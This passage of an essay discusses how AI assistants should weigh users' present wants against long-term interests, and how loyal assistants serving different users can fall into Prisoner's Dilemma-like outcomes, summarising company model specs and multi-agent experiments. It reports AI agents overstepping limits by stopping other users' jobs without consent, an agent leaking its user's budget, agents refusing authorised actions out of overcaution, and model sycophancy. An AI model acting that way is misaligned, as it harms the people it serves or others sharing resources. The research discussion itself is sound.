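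They are more specific about dependence. Claude should not encourage people to rely on it unless this is in their interest, and acceptable reliance is the kind a person would "endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the situation is different if she has said that she wants to improve her skills. Her earlier plan then has some weight against her later request. The reflection standard also brings in the standpoint of a user who has thought the matter over, which she may not have done on either Sunday or Monday. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, that is a privileged evaluation, and someone has to estimate it.

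OpenAI's equivalent document is its Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on 29 October 2026, based on five values: models should be faithful to what people intend, do as little harm as possible, be honest and open, support human agency, and show care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI describes the first value as the foundation and explains it as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them". Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A new subsection covers how the model should use earlier conversations and stored memories to understand what someone intends and prefers.

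That subsection matters for an assistant that serves plans, because it can't hold Alice to what she said on Sunday without remembering it. As summarized, though, the guidance treats memories as evidence of what she intends, which is different from treating them as binding commitments.

The emphasis on intent dates back at least to February 2025, when OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* said that models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. That month's version of the Spec also allowed the assistant to push back politely against requests that went against the user's best interests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found them similar both philosophically and in practice.

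OpenAI starts from what people intend, which is closest to serving their present plans, and adds limits to prevent harm. Anthropic asks Claude to weigh users' long-term flourishing directly, and adds respect for autonomy so that Claude doesn't impose its own idea of a good life. The companies' models will probably behave much the same in most conversations, since both companies want them to speak up about a bad idea and leave the decision to the user.

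Neither document reliably describes how the models behave. Askell and colleagues warn that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026). On the day it published the Spec, OpenAI also made the GPT-6 model used in free chats less flattering, according to its release notes in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

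### Measuring approval now and benefit later

Researchers have to follow an assistant's users for more than one conversation to find out whether it serves their long-term interests. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Long-term Measurements* that safety tests have mostly covered single interactions and so miss harms that build up slowly. For example, repeated mentions of depressive thoughts over several weeks may show that someone is getting worse, even though one mention may mean little.

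They describe several trials that lasted long enough to detect such changes:

| Trial | Length | What it examined |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | four weeks | loneliness and socializing among people who talked to a ChatGPT model |
| Kirk and colleagues | four weeks | psychological dependence on models that seek a relationship with the user |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | three weeks | how sycophantic AI affects people's views of their relationships |
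| Guingrich and Graziano | 21 days | how human users think a companion chatbot is, and the risks of this |
| Skjuve and colleagues | 12 weeks | intimacy and the disclosure of personal information |

Mitchell and colleagues also cite studies in which conversations with chatbots increased loneliness and emotional dependence and made people less inclined to help others. They report that users may overestimate how useful a model is to them and misjudge how much they depend on it. If so, a user's high rating at the end of a conversation is weak evidence that it did them good.

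These findings are evidence against using immediate approval to measure lifetime interests, but they don't show how often the two conflict. To estimate this, a trial would have to record how much people like each response, follow the same people for months, and compare assistants trained for immediate ratings with assistants trained for later outcomes. Even the trials in the table cover a very small part of a life. Mitchell and colleagues note that people drop out of long trials, and that those who stay may behave differently because they know researchers are reading their conversations.

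A model may itself tend to favour earlier or later rewards. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave several language models choices between earlier and later rewards, adapted from experiments on people, and compared the answers with those of a human sample. They also measured how much each model's choices changed when prompts encouraged it to think about the future rather than the present.

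Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later rewards when the prompt was future-oriented. They only partly adjusted their choices to the identity or location of the person they were deciding for. The models that reasoned correctly about time also tended to be future-oriented when deciding for themselves as AI systems. These models are now out of date, so the method is more useful than the results.

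Whether an assistant is wrong to adjust only partly to a user's impatience depends on whether it is meant to serve the user's present wants or lifetime interests. If two users differ only in impatience, an assistant that serves present wants should advise them differently, but one that serves lifetime interests should give them the same advice. If one user has a debt due tomorrow, both assistants should take that into account. A good test would vary users' impatience and circumstances separately. It should also vary the company's instructions, because if one sentence in a prompt can make an assistant's advice more patient, whoever writes the prompt has some control over how users spend and save.

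### Paternalism and exploitation

The usual objection to serving lifetime interests is that it is paternalistic. If Alice asks for her 10 on Monday and the assistant refuses for her own good, it treats her like a child. The assistant may also be wrong about what is good for her, since she knows things about her life that it doesn't.

This is mainly an objection to refusing, and an assistant can aim at Alice's lifetime interests even if it isn't allowed to refuse. Its designers can add a constraint against overriding her decisions about her own affairs, as they might add one against deceiving her. On Monday it could remind her of what she said on Sunday and then hand over the 10. Anthropic combines wellbeing and autonomy in much the same way.

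Even under the constraint, the assistant could still get its way by choosing when to mention an offer or how to describe it. It would also have an incentive to make Alice more patient, which might be good if it did so by showing her what waiting had earned her in the past. A reasonable test is whether the method would still work if she knew exactly what the assistant was doing and why.

A deeper form of the objection is that people may care about some things more than their own welfare. Ann would rather finish her mural than have the better life she would get from accountancy. An assistant that saw this as a mistake would be imposing a theory that she rejects. But Ann could have this preference before, during and after painting the mural, whereas Alice, the impatient user, prefers the smaller benefit only when she can have it immediately. A preference that appears only at the moment of temptation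 is weaker evidence of what someone cares about.

Serving only present wants, on the other hand, makes it easy to exploit people. Suppose Alice knows on Sunday that she will give in on Monday. Her assistant's company offers to lock the 10 away for a fee of 2, and she pays because waiting is worth 2.5 more to her than giving in. On Monday, the company offers to unlock it for another 2, which it hadn't mentioned before. She pays again because she prefers the remaining 8 to 15 tomorrow, which she values at half, or 7.5. Each purchase gave her what she wanted at the time, but she ends up with 10 − 4 = 6, when she would have had 10 without the company's offers.

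The assistant can avoid both dangers by relying on Alice's present plans. If she asks it on Sunday to make her wait, it can refuse her on Monday without imposing anyone else's idea of her good. But it would still be putting her Sunday request ahead of her Monday one, and it needs a way to tell when she has really changed her mind.

A delay would solve much of this problem for simple impatience. Suppose Alice can cancel the arrangement at any time, but the cancellation takes effect the next day. Cancelling on Monday would be too late to get her that day's 10. She also has no wish to cancel for Tuesday, because on Monday she still prefers to wait for the larger benefit from Tuesday's offer. If she cancels anyway, impatience can't be the explanation, and the assistant should accept that her plans or circumstances have changed. She would also need an exception for emergencies, which she might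 be tempted to misuse.

A one-day delay can't reveal slow changes. If the assistant has spent a year making Alice easier to please, she will have the same preferences on Monday as on Sunday and will endorse them on both days. To discover the change, someone would have to compare her with similar people who never used the assistant.

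## What happens when assistants serve different people

An assistant that serves only Alice may have to choose between her present wants and her lifetime interests, but it doesn't have to consider Bob. Once Bob has an assistant too, the two can interfere with each other. Assistants of the same user share an aim, but assistant 1, which serves Alice, and assistant 3, which serves Bob, have different aims. A well-known problem for moral theories that give people different aims therefore also applies to loyal assistants.

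### How loyalty can leave both users worse off

Suppose each assistant holds a reservation that is worth 1 to its own user and 2 to the other's user. It can keep the reservation for its own user or give it to the other one. The assistants can't communicate. These are the possible results:

| | Assistant 3 keeps its reservation for Bob | Assistant 3 gives its reservation to Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant 1 keeps its reservation for Alice | Alice 1, Bob 1 | Alice 3, Bob 0 |
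| Assistant 1 gives its reservation to Bob | Alice 0, Bob 3 | Alice 2, Bob 2 |

Whatever assistant 3 does, Alice gets 1 more if assistant 1 keeps its reservation. Likewise, Bob gets 1 more if assistant 3 keeps its reservation, whatever assistant 1 does. So two loyal assistants will both keep their reservations, and each user will get 1, though each would have got 2 if neither assistant had kept its reservation.

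Regan's case of two fathers who each favour their own child has the same structure. Parfit calls such cases Parent's Dilemmas, a form of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two people does better by putting himself first, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both put themselves first than if neither does. Parfit points out that this can happen even if nobody is selfish. If the prisoners' lawyers make the choice and each puts his own client first, both clients do worse. AI assistants are in much the same position as these lawyers.

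Parfit calls a theory *directly collectively self-defeating* if, when everyone successfully follows it, the aims it gives each person are achieved less well than if nobody had followed it. This criticism doesn't assume that assistant 1 should care about Bob. Alice got 1 and could have had 2, so the outcome is worse even if only her welfare counts.

The dilemma vanishes if both assistants serve Alice. Assistant 1 keeps its reservation for her, assistant 3 gives her the other one, and she gets 3, which is the best result by both assistants' standards. Bob gets nothing, so removing the dilemma doesn't make the result fair. If both assistants instead serve Alice and Bob equally, each gives its reservation to the person who values it more, and both users get 2.

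Assistants that serve the same user can still defeat their own aims if those aims also depend on something other than the user. Hammerton (2020), in *Agent-Relative Consequentialism and Collective Self-Defeat*, discusses a case by Andrew Forcehimes and Luke Semrau in which Charlie and Debbie will each kill three children. Each has a drug that can prevent either one of their own killings or two of the other's. If each tries to minimize their own killings, both treat themselves and each kills two children, whereas each would have killed only one if they had treated each other. Two faulty assistants that both serve Alice could face the same problem if each had to minimize its own deceptions of her.

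The problem can arise even with one user and one assistant if the aim changes over time. Parfit calls such cases Intertemporal Dilemmas. The impatient Alice faces one when her assistant gives her 10 every day, because each day she would prefer a policy of always waiting for the 15.

### Parfit's and Hammerton's repairs

Parfit proposes that when a theory is self-defeating in this way, everyone should ideally act so that each person's aims are better achieved. Both assistants should then give their reservations away. Since other people may not do their part, he adds that each should cooperate if they believe enough others will. "Enough" is the smallest number k of cooperators at which the people they care about do better than if nobody had cooperated.

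In the reservation case, k is 2. For a larger example, suppose ten assistants each serve a different user. Each assistant can either give its own user 1 or produce 3 for all ten users to share equally. If no assistant shares, every user gets 1. If three share, they produce 9, and their own users get only 0.9 each. If four share, their users get 1.2 each, so k is 4.

Each of those four assistants is still doing what is worse for its own user. If one stopped sharing, its user would get 0.9 from the other three plus 1 from its own assistant, for a total of 1.9 instead of 1.2. So loyalty alone won't make assistants share, even when enough others do, which is why Parfit needs an extra rule.

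Parfit makes an exception for some extreme cases involving parents. A mother who loves her child may be unable to let him die in order to save three of someone else's children, and he thinks it is better on the whole that parents have such love. He finds this excuse less plausible for governments that put their own citizens first. An assistant seems closer to a government, since it can serve Alice well without being too attached to her to cooperate.

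Parfit argues that if the parents could communicate, ordinary morality would already tell them to make a joint promise not to favour their own children, on condition that everyone else promises the same. Each parent would do best for their own child by joining. Loyal assistants would have the same reason to make a deal. But once assistant 3 has given its reservation to Alice, assistant 1 can do even better for her by breaking the deal. Other assistants therefore have little reason to trust one that cares only about its user's welfare. A rule against breaking agreements would sometimes leave Alice worse off, but it would also let her assistant make deals that benefit her.

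Hammerton adapts this solution to relative rankings by placing cooperation at the top of everyone's ranking, as in his reply to Regan. Assistant 1 would then rank "Alice 2, Bob 2" above "Alice 3, Bob 0", so its ranking would no longer depend only on Alice's welfare.

Neither repair guarantees cooperation. If each assistant expects the other to keep its reservation, either repair lets it keep its own, and the users still get 1 each. The repairs turn the dilemma into a problem of trust, which is easier to solve because neither assistant now has a reason to keep its reservation if it expects the other to give up theirs.

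Hammerton's best defence against the charge that his repair is ad hoc comes from Parfit, who thinks people often mistakenly consider only the effects of each act and ignore the combined effects of a set of acts. The charge matters less to someone designing assistants, who can choose a rule because it works well.

A designer also has a particular reason to care about collective results. Parfit doesn't think the Prisoner's Dilemma refutes the self-interest theory, because that theory is about what is rational for each individual, not what code a group should follow. But he notes that if people were choosing a code for everyone to follow, then by the self-interest theory itself they should choose a different one. A company that gives every copy of its model the same instruction is choosing such a code. So even a company that cares only about how well each of its users does shouldn't tell every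 copy simply to promote its own user's welfare when the users depend on shared resources.

### Pettit's charge of "moral civil war"

Philip Pettit objects to agent-relative theories more generally. In a 1997 passage that Hammerton quotes, he wrote that they lead to a kind of "moral civil war", in which each person has to advance their own particular cause.

Pettit (2000) gives a fuller argument in *Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability*. If it is right for Ann to keep her promise, it must be right for anyone in the same circumstances to keep theirs. Pettit thinks that judging an act right gives someone a reason to prefer that it happen, so Ann has a reason to prefer that everyone keep their promises. If she could get many other people to keep theirs by breaking her own, it is hard to see why she shouldn't. To resist this conclusion, she has to say that "right" refers to a different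 property for each person, as "prudent" does. Pettit compares people who accept this to patriots of different countries. They can understand one another because each loves a country, but they don't care about the same one.

Assistants can all have the instruction "promote your user's welfare" and still have no common goal, because each serves a different user.

Hammerton replies, as he does about Smith and Jones, that people are not permitted to manipulate others into acting wrongly, so the conflict is more limited than Pettit suggests. Pettit acknowledges in a footnote that his opponents may think Ben should let Ann do what is right for her. Similarly, Assistant 1 could leave Bob's bookings alone even if Alice would benefit from his losing them.

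This is a good answer to the charge of war, but it doesn't solve the dilemma. In the reservation case, neither assistant interferes with the other, and their users still get 1 each. An assistant instructed only to promote its user's welfare also has no rule against interfering, so its designer would have to add one.

### One agent for everyone or one agent each

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested what happens when AI agents serve different people who share a resource. They ran 77 scenarios in four settings, using up to five models. In each scenario, they compared a *coordinator*, one agent that serves all the users, with teams in which each user has a separate agent. Agents could exchange messages in only some of the teams.

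In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers wanted to run jobs overnight on a shared budget of tokens, the units of text that a model produces. The budget was too small for all the jobs. In another, four programmers wanted their changes merged into a piece of software before a deadline, but there wasn't time to check every change. The third was a fully booked clinic, where an agent could fit in an urgent patient only by moving a routine one. These are the results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, for teams that could exchange messages:

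| Setting and measure | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| token budget: value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| software release: value of merged changes, as a share of the best plan | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| clinic: urgent patient seen in time and routine patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

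Without messages, the teams sharing a token budget did far worse, at 7% for Opus 5 and 2% for Sonnet 5. In the fourth setting, groups arranged a shared food order or a booking, and one person had a special request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator met this request about twice as often as the teams did.

These results look like what the dilemma predicts, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of loyalty. Replacing a coordinator with a team changes whom each agent serves, but it also changes how many agents make decisions and who has the information. To isolate it, one would compare two teams with the same number of agents and the same information, one in which each agent serves one user and one in which every agent serves all the users.

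### Whether divided loyalty explains the gap

The dilemma is most likely to arise over the token budget. All the jobs started automatically, so if an agent did nothing, its user's jobs kept running and using up the budget. Cancelling some of them would have hurt its user and helped the others. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. The inactive agents may have been loyal to their users, or each may have left the problem to somebody else.

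In the token-budget scenario that Paliskara and colleagues print in full, four users wanted a total of 288 million tokens from a budget of 100 million, but loyalty required less conflict than one would expect from that gap. One user, who wanted 90 million, told her agent to postpone her work if the night was busy. Another, who wanted 72 million, told his to drop as many jobs as necessary. If both agents had followed these instructions, demand could have fallen to 126 million without disloyalty to anyone.

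Some agents fit Pettit's phrase. In this setting, agents running on OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Yet runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. Taking resources from other users can raise the total when their jobs matter less, though those users might reasonably object.

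The software release is closer to a direct test of loyalty. Paliskara and colleagues gave some teams a charter with instructions to treat the four changes as one release and put the most valuable work first. In the hardest scenario, this raised Opus 5's score from 65% to 81%, but in the other two its score fell to 86%, from 89% in one and 91% in the other. Sonnet 5 improved by three points in two scenarios and not at all in the third. If divided loyalty were the main problem, a shared aim should have helped more consistently. However, every agent's original instructions were already to get the most valuable set of changes merged, so the agents' aims may not have differed much.

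Agents can know that the most valuable work should come first without knowing which work that is. A definite order of priority helped Opus 5 more in the hardest scenario. When its agents knew the order in which the release manager wanted the changes merged, they reached 97%, compared with 79% for a coordinator without that order.

In the clinic, too, all the agents shared a rule to give same-day appointments to the patients with the greatest medical need. Opus 5's agents often failed by being too considerate of other patients. When every patient gave all the relevant facts in one call, 75% of the urgent patients who missed their deadline got an appointment on a later day because the agent left a routine patient in a slot that an agent concerned only with its own patient would have taken.

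Missing information explains much of the gap between the coordinator and the team for some models. In half the clinic scenarios, the facts about an urgent patient came in over several calls. The coordinator heard every call, but the team's calls often went to different agents. In these scenarios, GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 92.6% of the time as the coordinator and 56.9% as the team. When each patient gave all the facts at once, the rates were 96.8% and 92.8%. The team's agents served separate patients in both kinds of scenario, so their divided loyalty can't explain why the gap shrank. For Opus 5, the gap was almost as large when patients gave all the facts at once.

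Better instructions removed the gap. Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic agents not to send urgent patients away with an alternative to a same-day visit, to act on what they heard about other patients, and to book before ending a call. Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%, and Sonnet 5 teams rose from 65.3% to 91.8%, above the coordinator's 74.2%. Each patient still had a separate agent, which shows that divided loyalty was not the whole cause of the teams' earlier failures. The results don't show that teams are better, because the coordinators didn't get these instructions.

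The instruction to act on what agents heard about other patients did require them to look beyond their own callers. But for Opus 5, two sets of instructions without it worked about as well, which suggests that the stricter booking rule accounted for most of the effect.

Timing was a large part of the problem with group orders. In runs where a team placed its order or booking, someone sent the special request to the agent placing it 94–99% of the time, but that agent received the message before acting only 47–67% of the time. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases and stopped agents from checking out with unread messages, Opus 5 met the request in 73.1% of them, compared with 45.5% in reruns without that restriction.

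Separate loyalties may still matter. In about two thirds to three quarters of team runs, depending on the model, an agent made at least one change that went against the special request, but Paliskara and colleagues don't establish that these changes caused the worse results.

### Agents that fail even at their own aims

Other experiments show that agents can waste a shared resource even when cooperation wouldn't require any sacrifice. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave each of 16 agents one job to complete on either of two servers. Each agent's only aim was to complete its own job.

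In one version, nine agents still had jobs to finish in the last round. Server A could handle six jobs and server B two, so the group could have completed eight. The agents had just learned that A was working again after a failure, and they knew that a recovered server would stay available. In every run with Claude Haiku 5.5, all nine chose A, so three failed and B went unused. With the other eight choosing A, an agent had a six in nine chance of success there but would have been certain to succeed at B.

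Here, an agent could have helped both its own user and the group by switching, whereas in the reservation case an assistant can help the group only by leaving its own user worse off. The agents failed because they had the same information and reacted to it in the same way. With two other models, giving the agents different numbers, without explaining what the numbers were for, led them to spread their requests more evenly and complete more jobs, even though their aims hadn't changed.

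The same researchers found a more extreme example in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), where 50 agents running on a small GPT model chose between two identical roads every day. When they heard only which road had been less crowded the day before, the average journey took 64 minutes. When they were also warned that many drivers might switch to that road, about 96% of the agents stayed on the other one, and the average rose to 95 minutes. Any of them could have saved 69 minutes by being the only one to switch. Groups of people who got the same warning stayed close to an even split.

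In mixed groups, people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's averaged 44. If those agents had been choosing roads for users, the users would have done better to choose for themselves.

A common aim doesn't prevent this kind of failure either. In an earlier experiment that Ezaki and colleagues describe, agents shared a group loss and had a target number of participants. When they all saw the same identifying number, they reasoned from it in the same way and made the same choice. With private random numbers, they did about as well as if they had chosen independently. So a group's bad results alone don't show that its members' loyalties conflict.

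We also can't assume that agents serving different users are each loyal to their own user. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) studied agents that represent one party while talking to another, such as a seller in a negotiation. Such an agent can fail its user by revealing private facts, giving in to pressure or showing how eager the user is for a deal. It can also be too cautious and refuse to do things its user has authorized. In a rental negotiation described in *Loyal Agents: Training LLM Agents to Protect Principal Interests* (2026), the model GPT-5.5 disclosed its user's budget. The instruction to serve Alice specifies an assistant's intended aim but doesn't guarantee that the assistant will pursue it well.

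### What a designer can change

To avoid the dilemma, a designer could change the *beneficiary* by having one assistant serve everyone who shares the resource. This suits a clinic or a group of friends ordering dinner, but works less well for people on opposite sides of a negotiation, because one assistant would know both the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept. The assistant would also need a rule for dividing the difference between those two prices, which is what the buyer and seller disagree about.

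Another option is to change the *ranking*, for example by giving other people's welfare a weight of w, as in the case of the delayed plane. In the reservation case, keeping the reservation is worth 1 to the assistant and giving it away is worth 2w, so the assistant gives it away if w is more than a half. If both assistants give theirs away, both users get 2. Similarly, Paliskara and colleagues recommend research on training agents to consider the welfare of other agents and their users.

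The drawback is that such an assistant gives away its reservation whatever the other assistant does. If Alice's assistant has a w of 0.6 and Bob's has a w of 0, Alice gets nothing and Bob gets 3. Parfit's rule protects her better because it requires her assistant to cooperate only if it expects enough others to cooperate too.

A designer can also leave each assistant's beneficiary and ranking unchanged and add *rules for dealing with other assistants*. These rules could require an assistant to keep agreements, leave other users' bookings alone and read its messages before committing to anything. If many assistants have the same information, a rule could tell them to choose at random or take turns, so that they don't all try to use the same server at once. Users might accept such rules more readily than an assistant that weighs their interests against a stranger's, since the assistant would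 still take their side within the rules.

A company can impose these rules only on its own assistants. If Alice's and Bob's assistants come from different companies, each company can do better for its own customers by letting its assistants keep their reservations while the other company's assistants give theirs away. The companies then face the same dilemma as their assistants. They could agree that each will follow the rules as long as the other does, but each would need a way to check how the other's assistants behave.
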